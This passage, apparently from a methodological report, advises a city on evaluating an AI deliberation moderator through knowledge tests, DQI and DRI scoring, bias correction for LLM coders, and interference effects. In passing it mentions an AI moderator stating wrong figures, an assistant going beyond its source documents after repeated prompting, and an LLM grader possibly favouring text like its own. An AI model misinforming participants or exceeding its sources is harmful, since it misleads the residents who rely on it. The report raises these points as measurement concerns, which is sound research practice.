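| Took the first quiz | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Skipped it | 55 | 59 | 4 |

Here the tool raises scores by 10 points among people who already know what the questions will be and by 4 points among everyone else. The city would not start the evening with a quiz in ordinary use, so it needs the 4-point figure. The drawback is that the difference between those two effects has twice the standard error of the tool's average effect. A simpler option is to drop the first quiz. Randomization still makes the arms comparable, but the estimate will be less precise.

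Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used unresearched topics as a control. In their main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated true and false statements on four topics, researched two randomly chosen topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, beliefs became more accurate especially on the researched topics. This suggests that they also improved somewhat on the others, perhaps because people had seen the questions before. Comparing researched with unresearched topics removes that improvement from the estimate of what people learned through research. It doesn't show whether people focused their research on statements they remembered from the first questionnaire. Testing that would require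 a group that had never seen the questionnaire.

People learned about as much with the chatbots as with the search engine. Researching a topic improved accuracy by 0.26 in the statistical model's units, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google, while people with either tool learned more than people with no help. A trial that compares an AI tool only with no help therefore can't show whether people learned more from the AI than they would have from an ordinary search.

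### What the AI mentioned and what it got wrong

Suppose the moderator often tells groups how many buses will run each hour, and someone who has read the transcripts adds a test question about it. Residents who had the moderator will score higher, even if they learned less about everything else. The city can prevent this by having someone write the questions from the briefing before the vendor configures the tool. Ash and colleagues wrote theirs from the voter guide, independently of the chatbot's development.

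Both arms also need access to the same facts. If only the AI has a document on costs, a question about costs tests who had the document, so the unaided groups should receive it too.

AI tools can also teach people false things. If the moderator tells a group that a permit will cost $90 when the briefing gives $60, the members may remember $90 and feel sure of it. An average score can hide such mistakes if the AI helped on other questions. Researchers should check a sample of the AI's factual claims against the briefing, and see whether the groups that heard a false claim chose the matching wrong answer. Including false statements in the quiz, as Luettgau and colleagues did, also helps show whether people have come to believe them.

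### With the chatbot open, and a week later

Ash and colleagues left the chatbot or guide open beside the quiz and paid 20 cents for each correct answer. Of the chatbot's 6,805 recorded exchanges, 2,376 began with a participant pasting in a survey question, so the scores partly measure how well the chatbot answers quiz questions. The researchers also worded the answers so that a simple text search of the guide wouldn't find them, which hindered participants with the guide but not those who could paste the question into the chatbot.

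About a week later, 1,169 of the participants answered three more questions without either tool. The two groups' scores differed by 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus about 3 points. The first results imply an advantage of about 9 points on the same mix of basic and in-depth questions, so probably no more than a third of that advantage remained. The later result is the relevant one for residents who must argue about bus lanes from memory, while the first applies to voters who can keep the chatbot open as they fill in a ballot at home.

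People may keep a changed attitude after forgetting the facts behind it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that UK adults in a 2025 study retained 36 to 42 percent of the immediate attitude change a month after political conversations with GPT-4o. A delayed questionnaire should therefore repeat the opinion questions as well as the quiz.

Even when researchers remove the tool, people at home can ask their own chatbot for the answers. If deliberating with an AI gets residents used to consulting one, more people in that arm may do so, and their scores will look like learning. The city could avoid this by holding the quiz in a supervised room. Online, it could refrain from paying for correct answers, set a short time limit, and include a question so obscure that a correct answer almost certainly means someone looked it up. (People who let a chatbot complete the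 entire survey raise a wider problem, because that corrupts every outcome.)

### Two assistants and a redesigned street

*Beyond the Townhall* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive a briefing on a plan to give road space to bicycles and trees, either as first-person video with narration or as still images and text. Participants in both arms could also talk about the plan with two AI assistants. Flo answered factual questions from project documents, and Gustavo asked participants to reflect on trade-offs and other people's perspectives. Because both arms had both assistants, comparing the arms can't show whether people learned from the AI.

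Participants wrote down everything they remembered after the briefing and before they met the assistants. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 195 people. In a later version, which covers 200, the video group wrote an average of 22.3 words and the text group 15.9. Length is a poor measure of knowledge, since a person can write more without remembering more. The content is better evidence. People who saw the video recalled more numbers accurately, and more than twice as many explained that planting at different heights supports a wider range of species. These results show the effect of the video, but they don't show whether Flo taught anyone anything. To test that, the researchers would have had to withhold Flo from a random half of participants and measure recall after the conversations.

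The briefing left out the project's cost and construction timeline, but the assistants had both. Thirty-six percent of participants asked Flo about the cost and 15 percent about the timeline, so a later quiz on those facts would mostly have shown who had asked. When the researchers checked the assistants' answers, they found one conversation in which an assistant went beyond its documents after repeated prompting, and a handful of others in which it converted figures into a participant's own units. The information was correct each time.

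The first version claimed that better recall had shifted people's attention toward benefits for the community. In the later version, the researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish this, because the video could have caused both changes directly. They also measured everything in a single session, so nobody knows how long the recall advantage lasted.

### Student Compass in Turku

A trial at the University of Turku in Finland comes closer to the city's question. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe an experiment with about 400 students who discussed the use of AI in higher education. The experiment separately varies whether AI is used to learn about the topic and whether it is used to bring different viewpoints together. Surveys before and after the discussion measure knowledge. The design should therefore show which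 use of AI, if either, helps people learn.

In April 2026, 470 students met online for an event called Student Compass, according to its final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026). They spent about two hours in 86 small groups, each with a trained human facilitator. Students wrote questions and received answers from university experts and from an AI agent built for the event. A language model also helped develop recommendations. On average, students rated their opportunities to speak 9.0 out of 10 and the respect they received 9.5. The report contains no knowledge scores and leaves the language model's effects to later publications, so it doesn't show whether AI helped anyone learn.

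Using an AI agent to discuss AI in university studies will complicate the quiz results. A student who gets a poor answer from the agent has learned something about the topic, whether or not the quiz covers it. This would not happen in a trial on a topic unrelated to AI, such as bus lanes.

### Feeling better informed

Asking residents how much they learned is easier than testing them, but their answers may depend on how they feel about AI. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users tended to agree that it had improved their grasp of politics, with a median answer of 5 on a seven-point scale. Daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain compared with people who rarely or never used one, and people with a positive attitude to AI also reported larger gains. The ratings don't show whether frequent users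 really learn more, perhaps because they ask better questions, or just give chatbots more credit.

Trials should measure both participants' knowledge and their confidence in it, as Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka did in *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026). They tested people in the United States and India on a political issue before and after a chatbot conversation, and separately asked how confident people were in their understanding. If confidence rises but scores don't, the tool has made people feel better informed but hasn't taught them more about the issue.

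A measure that combines confidence and accuracy can improve when only accuracy has changed. Ash and colleagues report that their chatbot made overconfidence, meaning high certainty in a wrong answer, 55 percent less common on in-depth questions. But wrong answers also became 56 percent less common. People with the chatbot seem to have made fewer mistakes without getting better at recognizing them.

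### Knowing the other side's reasons

A resident can answer every question about permit prices correctly and still not know why shopkeepers oppose the plan. Researchers can measure whether people know such reasons by asking them to list all the reasons they can think of for and against the plan, before and after the discussion. Coders who don't know which arm a list came from merge duplicates and count the distinct reasons. The most useful count is the number of reasons for the side the person disagrees with. If a supporter lists four reasons for the plan and one against before the discussion, then four for and three against afterward, the score rises from 1 to 3. Fluent writers produce longer lists, so the analysis should adjust for each person's first list. The count doesn't measure how good each argument is, which requires a different kind of coding.

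In a stricter test, sometimes called an ideological Turing test, supporters try to state the opponents' case well enough that opponents accept it as their own. Real opponents judge the statements without knowing who wrote them. Some statements should come from other opponents, to set a realistic maximum. Suppose the judges accept 80 percent of statements by fellow opponents, 44 percent by supporters from unaided groups, and 52 percent by supporters from moderated groups. The moderator has then closed 8 points of the 36-point gap between unaided supporters and real opponents.

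Judges might accept a statement because it is vague. Few opponents would object to "the plan will make life harder for some people", so the city should also ask the judges whether each statement includes the reasons that matter most to them. Residents should write without a chatbot, since a language model could probably write a statement that opponents would accept. With three judges per statement, testing 600 residents would require 1,800 judgments. To save time, the city may prefer to test a random quarter of the residents.

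## How can the quality of reasoning be measured?

A resident who can list the other side's reasons may still ignore them once the discussion starts. To measure how well people reason together, researchers can score what they say with a scheme such as the widely used Discourse Quality Index (DQI). They can also use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which uses survey answers to measure how well the policies people support fit the reasons they accept.

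### Scoring two messages about bus lanes

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues designed the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) for parliamentary debates and based it on Habermas's account of how people should argue (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003). Coders score only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. They score whether speakers could talk without interruption, how fully they justify their demands, and whether they appeal to the common good. They also score respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and any attempt at compromise. The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

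Suppose one resident writes, "Scrap the bus lanes. Bus passengers are freeloaders." Another writes, "Shopkeepers worry about losing parking, and that's a fair point. But buses get stuck behind parked cars, so a separate lane would make them faster. More people would then leave the car at home, so the air would be cleaner." The table shows how both messages score on three of the seven categories, using the codes that Li and colleagues adapted for online chat.

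| Category | "Freeloaders" message | "Fair point" message |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1: gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the demand | 3: gives two complete justifications |
| Respect for groups (0–2) | 0: makes only negative remarks about passengers | 1: makes no positive or negative remarks about a group |
| Counterarguments (0–3) | 0: mentions none | 3: mentions one and calls it fair |
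| Sum | 1 | 7 |

The second message is clearly better, but some of the scoring is odd. Calling an opponent's argument fair earns as many points as supplying two complete justifications. The message would also keep its 7 points if the claim that buses get stuck behind parked cars were false, because coders check whether a reason connects to a demand, not whether it is true. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) note that the index doesn't capture the substance of arguments, sincerity or the context of the discussion. There is also no agreed score above which a discussion counts as good, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*. A trial can therefore show that moderated groups scored higher than unaided ones, but not that either deliberated well.

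### A story about a missed appointment

A third resident writes, "My mother missed two hospital appointments last winter because her bus was stuck behind parked cars. Please build the lanes." Under the original rules, a conclusion supported only by an illustration gets 1 point for justification, the same as the remark about freeloaders. (A coder could award 2 points if everyone in the discussion would obviously understand the implied link.)

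Critics object that such rules favor people who have learned to argue formally. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) explains that some theorists associate deduction from general principles with a masculine style of speaking, and more tentative, personal and emotional speech with a feminine one. Stories may also do something that formal arguments can't, since a study by Polletta and Lee, quoted in the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, found that the ambiguity of stories made them useful to people with marginalized views.

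Later coding schemes address this by adding categories for type II deliberation, which includes emotion, humor and storytelling. *Storytelling (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)* describes a variable covering experiences and narratives from participants' own lives. If each story added a point to the total, a group could raise its score by replacing reasons with anecdotes, so it seems better to report the number of stories in each arm separately from the total. If the city's AI moderator kept turning residents' experiences into abstract arguments, the justification score might rise while the number of stories fell, and the council should know about both.

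### From reasons to policies

The DRI doesn't use transcripts at all. Researchers calculate it in four steps, usually both before and after a deliberation:

1. Each participant rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a handful of policies.
2. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the considerations. It is 1 if the two people order the statements identically and −1 if they order them in exactly opposite ways.
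3. They calculate the same correlation for the pair's policy rankings.
4. They take the gap between the two correlations and average it over all pairs.

In the formula that Flechtner (2026) gives in *The Deliberative Deficit*, this becomes

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C<sub>i</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>) − ρ(P<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>j</sub>)|

where C<sub>i</sub> stands for person *i*'s ratings of the considerations, P<sub>i</sub> for the same person's policy ranking, and ρ for the correlation. A score of 1 means that every pair agrees about policies exactly as much as it agrees about considerations, and an average gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0. The table shows invented correlations for three residents.

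| Pair | Before: considerations | Before: policies | Gap | After: considerations | After: policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gap falls from 0.57 to 0.17, so the index rises from −0.13 to 0.67, although nobody has changed their policy ranking. On this measure, a group can reason better without moving closer to consensus. Cleo at first agreed with most of the others' beliefs but opposed the plans they favored. The discussion made clear which of their beliefs she rejects, so her opposition now makes sense to everyone.

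People can also close the gap by changing their minds about policies. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. At the start, its members largely agreed on the considerations but not on what to do. The researchers attribute this mismatch to political slogans. After deliberation, the jurors' preferences had moved into line with their shared beliefs, and the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

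The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose in 16 of 19 forums. Most of these results are simple before-and-after comparisons, but a study in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group that only answered the surveys. The index rose in both deliberating groups but not in the control group. Conformity could also raise the score if people copied one another's beliefs as well as their policy preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants answer in private, and that the fit between agreement on beliefs and agreement on policies also improved among pairs who still disagreed.

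The DRI has a limitation too, because researchers don't judge whether the considerations are true. A group that shares a misconception about bus lanes and draws the same conclusions from it will score well. An AI tool might also raise the index by giving everyone the same ready-made set of reasons and policies. Niemeyer and colleagues looked for a similar effect from experts who framed the issue and found no sign of one. But those experts were human and had different views, whereas all of the city's moderated groups would hear from the same model.

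### Seven minutes of reflection, ten of discussion

The trial by Li and colleagues is the most informative use of the DQI to test an AI deliberation aid so far. It covered three American policy debates: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated the policy. Then 128 groups prepared with the questioning chatbot, 132 reflected in writing and 131 watched the unrelated video.

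Each group then had a ten-minute text discussion with no AI present. The primary outcome was the average DQI score of the group's relevant messages. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. Two-sided groups had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 two-sided groups | 88 one-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reflection vs. video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
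| AI reflection vs. written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection vs. video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The gain is modest, but large for seven minutes of preparation.

The benefit appears only in two-sided groups, which makes sense, since people have few counterarguments to respect when everyone agrees. However, there were so few one-sided groups that their estimates are very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the effect of AI reflection, compared with the video, was 0.24 DQI points larger in two-sided groups, with a standard error of about 0.18. The trial therefore suggests that AI reflection helps two-sided groups more, but doesn't establish it.

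It is also unclear which aspect of the discussions improved. Li and colleagues made three comparisons in each of the seven categories. The only significant result among the 21 was that justifications were better after AI reflection than after written reflection (p = 0.035). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 comparisons.

People in the AI arm were also more likely to look up information elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing more about the policy. Their opinions didn't change more than other participants' did. Between the first survey and the last, ratings moved by an average of 0.73 points out of 7 in the AI arm, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 after the video.

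### Who did the coding?

A language model, Gemma, scored all 10,486 messages. Its instructions did not mention the experimental condition, so the scoring was blind in the usual sense. But Gemma had also conducted the reflection conversations. People who had just talked with it for seven minutes may have picked up its phrases or its tendency to weigh both sides, and a model may give high scores to writing that resembles its own.

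Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore the messages, and the two models' scores for groups had a correlation of 0.88. This is reassuring, though Google makes both models. A more direct test would be to re-estimate the treatment effect using scores from another company's model or from people.

The researchers also had people score 108 of the messages, with three people rating each. The table compares the raters' combined scores with Gemma's on the 89 messages that both labeled relevant.

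| Category | Same score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 61% | 0.74 |
| Counterarguments | 43% | 0.49 |
| Respect for groups | 73% | 0.05 |
| Total score | 15% | 0.70 |

Gemma and the human coders gave the same score for respect for groups 73 percent of the time, yet the correlation was close to zero. This can happen when nearly all messages belong in the same category. Suppose 90 of 100 messages are neutral about groups and 10 are disrespectful. A coder that labels every message neutral will be right 90 percent of the time without finding a single insult. For this reason, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

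κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. In the example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

*Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science* (2022) notes that expert coding is slow, which keeps datasets small, and that some categories are much rarer than others. With language models, researchers can code far more text. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared several openly available models and used the one that best balanced accuracy, size and efficiency to code 64,223 German-language comments on X about climate change. They concluded that language models can reliably detect type II features, even though these are often rare and implicit.

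They also found that public speakers were mostly civil and rational, while other users were more often humorous, angry or rude, and engaged more with one another. This comparison depends on the model making similar mistakes with both groups. If it misclassified irony as rudeness more often for other users than for public speakers, part of the difference would come from the model's errors. The same problem can arise when a trial compares two arms.

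### When coding errors favor one arm

Suppose a model has to decide whether each message contains a complete justification. It detects a share *s* of the messages that do and wrongly counts a share *f* of those that don't. If the true share is *p*, the model will report

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the model detects 80 percent of complete justifications and wrongly counts 10 percent of other messages as complete justifications. If the true shares are 40 percent in the unaided arm and 50 percent in the AI arm, the measured shares will be 38 and 45 percent. Equal error rates in both arms shrink the 10-point effect to 7 points, but they would not create a difference if the true shares were the same.

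If a model that rates messages has different error rates in the two arms of an experiment, it can report a difference that doesn't exist. For example, people in the AI arm might learn to write "therefore" and "on balance" without giving better reasons. The model might then wrongly count 20 percent of their poorly reasoned messages as well reasoned, compared with 10 percent in the unaided arm. If the true share of well-reasoned messages is 40 percent in both arms, and the model recognizes 80 percent of them, it will report 38 percent for the unaided arm and 44 percent for the AI arm.

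The city can correct this by having people code a random sample of messages from each arm, without telling them which arm a message came from. The corrected estimate for an arm is

(model's average over all messages) + (average of human score − model score in the sample)

Suppose the model codes 3,000 messages per arm and people code 300 of them. In those 300, the share people find is 2 points higher than the model's in the unaided arm and 4 points lower in the AI arm. The corrected shares are 38 + 2 = 40 percent in the unaided arm and 44 − 4 = 40 percent in the AI arm, so the false 6-point effect disappears.

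The correction makes the standard error larger because it depends on only 300 messages per arm. In this example, the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 if the city had ignored the model and used only the human codes. Both figures ignore the grouping of messages. So a model that makes this many mistakes saves very little hand-coding, and a more accurate one would save more. The hand-coded sample must be random, because the model's errors on messages that look difficult may differ from its errors on the rest.

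Li and colleagues had people check 36 messages from each condition, which is enough to find a very inaccurate coder but far too few to detect a difference of a few points between conditions. The correction also assumes that the human scores are correct, so the bias will remain if words like "therefore" mislead people too.

### Better text or better thinking?

Even with perfect coding, AI aids pose a unique problem because they can raise a message's score without improving its sender's reasoning. Suppose a rephrasing assistant turns "Bus passengers are freeloaders" into "I understand that many people depend on the bus, but I'm concerned about the cost to taxpayers." Coders would be right to give the new message a higher DQI score, because it is more respectful and better reasoned, but the resident may have done nothing except click "accept".

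Chwalisz and colleagues draw on David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen an ability and tools that replace it. They place an AI that drafts someone's contribution in the second category, and argue that a tool should leave participants more capable after the process than before it.

To test this, researchers can give both arms an unaided follow-up task. Two weeks after the event, for example, residents could meet in groups without the tool to discuss a new question, such as whether to shorten library opening hours. Coders would then score the transcripts without knowing who had used the tool. The table shows invented DQI scores.

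| | During the event | Two weeks later, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided groups | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI groups, if the tool improved only the text | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| AI groups, if people learned to reason better | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| AI groups, if people came to depend on the tool | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The scores during the event are the same in all three AI scenarios, so a trial that ended with the event couldn't distinguish them. The new topic also matters, because people who discuss bus lanes again may repeat sentences the tool wrote for them. For a quicker task, residents could list reasons for and against the new proposal, as in the test of whether they knew the other side's case.

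The self-reflection trial partly solves the problem, because participants wrote their own messages in a discussion without AI. But they discussed the policy they had just reflected on, and they began soon after the chat, so the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot taught them anything lasting.

Better text is still valuable if it leads readers to respond more thoughtfully. A city that plans to use a rephrasing assistant at every meeting may reasonably care about the quality of the discussions held with it, even if residents reason no better without it. But the city should not describe that benefit as an improvement in residents' reasoning.

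### Sixty models and 190 citizens

Language models can produce polished arguments without reasoning consistently. In *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, Veri (2026) summarizes a study that compared 60 models with 190 citizens. From 24 deliberative events, the researchers selected the nine in which deliberation had significantly improved the coherence of the group's reasoning. They then used the DRI to test whether each model's answers linked reasons and policies as the citizens' answers did. Only four models reproduced the citizens' patterns in more than 60 percent of tests.

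A model that fails this test may still reason consistently in its own way, because the test measured how closely models resembled particular groups of people. The choice of standard also strongly affects the result. Flechtner describes an earlier comparison of 54 models with 526 people. The average DRI was 0.18 for models and 0.34 for people, but more than half of the models did about as well as people on average.

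Flechtner also had groups of five AI agents deliberate about 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. An automated measure based on the DQI gave their discussions 2.94 points out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for people at a European deliberative poll. When the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by 0.029 (95 percent interval from −0.004 to 0.076), compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The agents wrote respectful, well-justified messages but rarely defended positions that really conflicted.

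This may be partly because the agents began with only about a third of the diversity of opinion found among people, so they had fewer differences to work through. The experiment also used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, and newer ones may do better. It tested AI agents talking to one another, not people using an AI aid. Still, the result gives the city a reason to measure the DRI as well as the DQI, because a tool that helps residents sound like those agents could raise the DQI without raising the DRI.

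### One primary outcome

The city could measure opinions, knowledge and reasoning, but it should choose one primary outcome before the trial starts. Opinion change is unsuitable because neither direction is better in itself. Knowledge would suit a tool that answers factual questions. The city's moderator summarizes and encourages quiet members to speak, so the quality of reasoning in the discussion is closest to its purpose. The city could use each group's average DQI score as the primary outcome, scoring only messages that residents wrote themselves and using a hand-coded sample to correct the scores. For a rephrasing assistant, the unaided follow-up task would be a better choice, because the assistant writes part of the text that coders would score in the discussion. The follow-up task would also suit the deliberation.io trial, whose thoughtfulness score rated comments that people wrote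 during the experiment.

Choosing one outcome matters because every extra test is another chance to be fooled by luck. If a tool has no effect at all, a test at the 5 percent level will correctly find nothing 95 percent of the time. The chance that five independent tests all find nothing is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive. (Outcomes in the same trial are usually related, which tends to lower this figure.)

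The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. With five outcomes, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The table applies the correction to invented results for five outcomes that the city treats as equally important.

| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
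|---|---|---|---|
| DQI score | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Knowledge | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| DRI | 0.028 | 0.0167 | No |
| Reasons listed for the other side | 0.038 | Not tested | No |
| Follow-up task | 0.300 | Not tested | No |

Without a correction, four of the five results would have counted as significant. If the city had named the DQI score as its only primary outcome, it could have tested that result at the ordinary 5 percent level and applied the correction to the other four.

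Li and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is more lenient than the standard Holm correction. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. The p-values were 0.009 for AI reflection against the video, 0.026 for AI reflection against written reflection, and 0.704 for written reflection against the video. After the correction they became 0.026, 0.039 and 0.704, so both benefits of AI reflection remained significant. The Holm correction would double the middle value to 0.052, just over the 0.05 threshold. A refinement of Holm's method for comparing three groups would keep that result significant, because if AI reflection and the video differ, written reflection can't have the same effect as both. The evidence that AI reflection beats the video is therefore fairly solid, but its advantage over written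 reflection is close enough to the threshold that another trial should check it.

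## What if participants influence one another?

The calculations so far have assumed no interference, meaning that each group's score depends only on what the lottery assigned to that group. Fresh and Shin make the same assumption for individuals. The assumption is usually safe in a trial of a blood pressure pill, where one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient, but it fails in deliberation, where people are supposed to affect one another. If an assistant helps Ana turn an insult into a question and Ben reads the question, his answers in the final survey depend partly on Ana's assignment.

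### Within groups, between groups and through the tool

Influence within a group biases the results when only some members have the tool. Suppose a rephrasing assistant makes messages milder, and everyone who reads them feels better understood. Members without the assistant benefit too, so comparing them with members who have it understates the benefit.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose six residents share a 60-minute discussion in which each would normally speak for 10 minutes. Three of them get private prompts to speak up and now talk for 12 minutes each, which leaves 8 minutes for each of the others. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of 4 minutes, but the average speaking time is still 10 minutes. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call such effects diversionary. One of their examples is a job training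 program that creates no jobs and only helps trainees get jobs that would have gone to someone else.

Influence between groups usually shrinks the measured effect. Residents from different groups may be married to each other or post in the same neighborhood forum. Suppose the moderator raises knowledge by 5 points, and a fifth of the unaided residents pick up half that benefit from neighbors before they take the quiz. The unaided average rises by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points, so the measured effect is 4.5 points.

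Press coverage can bias the comparison more because it reaches so many people. If the local paper prints the best arguments from the moderated groups, both arms may improve, and the difference between them won't include whatever improvement they share. Contact between the arms can also exaggerate an effect, for instance if unaided residents put in less effort because they hear that other groups got a moderator.

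The tool can also carry content from one group to another. If it publishes its summaries where unaided groups can read them, the measured effect shrinks. If it passes arguments only between moderated groups, the unaided groups' scores are unaffected. But if those arguments help later groups, the average effect across the trial will understate the tool's effect by the end. The moderated groups will also resemble one another more than independent groups would, so the usual standard errors will be too small.

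Switching off the tool's memory prevents this, but developers may want a tool that learns. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the learning from the test. They collected discussions from 144 groups of three and used most of them to develop 53 written rules for an AI facilitator. They then used the finished rules with 154 new groups, so these groups couldn't affect one another through the tool. The new groups reported less friction than the earlier ones (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the facilitator sent about 25 percent fewer messages.

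However, the researchers compared the new groups with earlier ones that had used hand-written instructions, and they didn't randomly assign participants to the two studies. The later participants expected less from AI facilitation before they began (3.93 against 4.10), so the two samples differed in at least one relevant way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for these expectations doesn't make the comparison randomized. They could have solved the problem by randomly assigning the 154 new groups to the old instructions or the new rules.

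### An assistant for one of two people

Argyle, Bail and colleagues' trial of a rephrasing assistant shows how much an AI aid can affect someone who isn't using it. The researchers recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 to chat in pairs about American gun laws. Each pair matched someone who wanted stricter laws with someone who thought the laws were about right or too strict.

The experiment randomly assigned whole conversations to treatment or control. In a treated conversation, only one partner had the assistant, which ran on GPT-3. It intervened at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, whatever the message said. Each time it offered three rewordings: one restated the partner's point, one affirmed that people can legitimately disagree, and one was more polite. The person could send any of them, edit them or keep the original. People accepted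 about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

Afterwards, everyone rated the quality of the conversation, meaning how understood and respected they had felt, and answered questions about democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same hearing one wants for oneself. In conversations where the assistant made at least one suggestion, users' partners rated quality about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable control conversations did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. The users did not report better conversations, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners'. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect on either group.

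Argyle and colleagues included conversations in which nobody used the assistant, so they did not have to rely on comparing users with their own partners. From that comparison alone, they would have wrongly concluded that the assistant lowered conversation quality by roughly 4 points and had no effect on reciprocity.

*Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* gives a notation for such effects in pairs. Write Y(a, b) for a person's outcome, where a is 1 if the person has the assistant and b is 1 if the partner does. In the formulas that *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (2026) sets out, E stands for the average over people:

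- Effect of one's own assistant: E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]
- Effect of the partner's assistant: E[Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]
- Effect when both have one: E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The gun trial estimates the first two effects but not the third, because no conversation had two assistants. A city that builds an assistant into its platform would probably give it to everyone, so it needs an estimate of the third. The benefits might add up, but people might find validating remarks hollow when a machine writes them for both sides.

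### Who stayed for four suggestions?

Argyle and colleagues intended each treated conversation to last until the user had received four suggestions, and each control conversation to last equally long. Only 698 people, or 44 percent, were in conversations that lasted that long. An average over everyone therefore includes many people who received little or none of the intended treatment.

The researchers also compared treated conversations that had at least one, two, three or four suggestions with control conversations long enough to have received the same number. With all four suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

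These comparisons are fair only if the assistant doesn't affect who stays in the conversation. Suppose it has no effect on anyone's ratings but annoys some angry people into leaving. Of 100 people in control conversations, 40 calm people and 20 angry people stay to the end. Of 100 in treated conversations, 40 calm people and only 8 angry people stay. If calm people give a rating of 80 and angry people 40, the average is 66.7 among the controls who stay and 73.3 among the treated people who stay. The subgroup analysis would show a benefit of almost 7 points even though the assistant changed no one's rating. If the assistant instead persuaded angry people to stay, the analysis would understate its benefit.

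Argyle and colleagues report several tests that support the assumption. The assumption is also much more plausible for one suggestion than for four. Before the first suggestion appeared, treated conversations differed from control conversations only in that the user had seen a short tutorial, so the assistant had little chance to drive anyone away. By the fourth suggestion, it had interrupted the user three times. The estimates of 4 and 2.5 points are therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of 6.

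Even if the 6-point estimate is right for the people who stayed, it doesn't show that extra suggestions caused the extra benefit. People who stay for a long conversation with a political opponent may respond better to each suggestion. To measure the effect of the number of suggestions, researchers could assign some users to receive one and others four, then analyze everyone they assigned, including people who left early.

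### From pairs to groups that people can leave

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* later extended message suggestions from pairs to groups. Participants discussed a political topic for four rounds and could change groups after each one, which about a third did each time. Because people who moved could carry an assistant's influence into a new group, the researchers randomized whole sessions of 6 to 15 people. The main experiment had 20 sessions with no assistant, 20 with an assistant that argued firmly for the user's own view, and 20 with an assistant that also acknowledged the other members' views.

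People using the assistant that acknowledged other views became less likely to be grouped with others who agreed with them than they were in sessions without AI. The assistant that promoted the user's own view had no such effect, and its users' groups moved further apart in average opinion than groups without AI. The gun trial had shown that one design could improve conversations between opponents. The newer experiment shows that the assistant's instructions matter a great deal, since both versions ran on GPT-4o.

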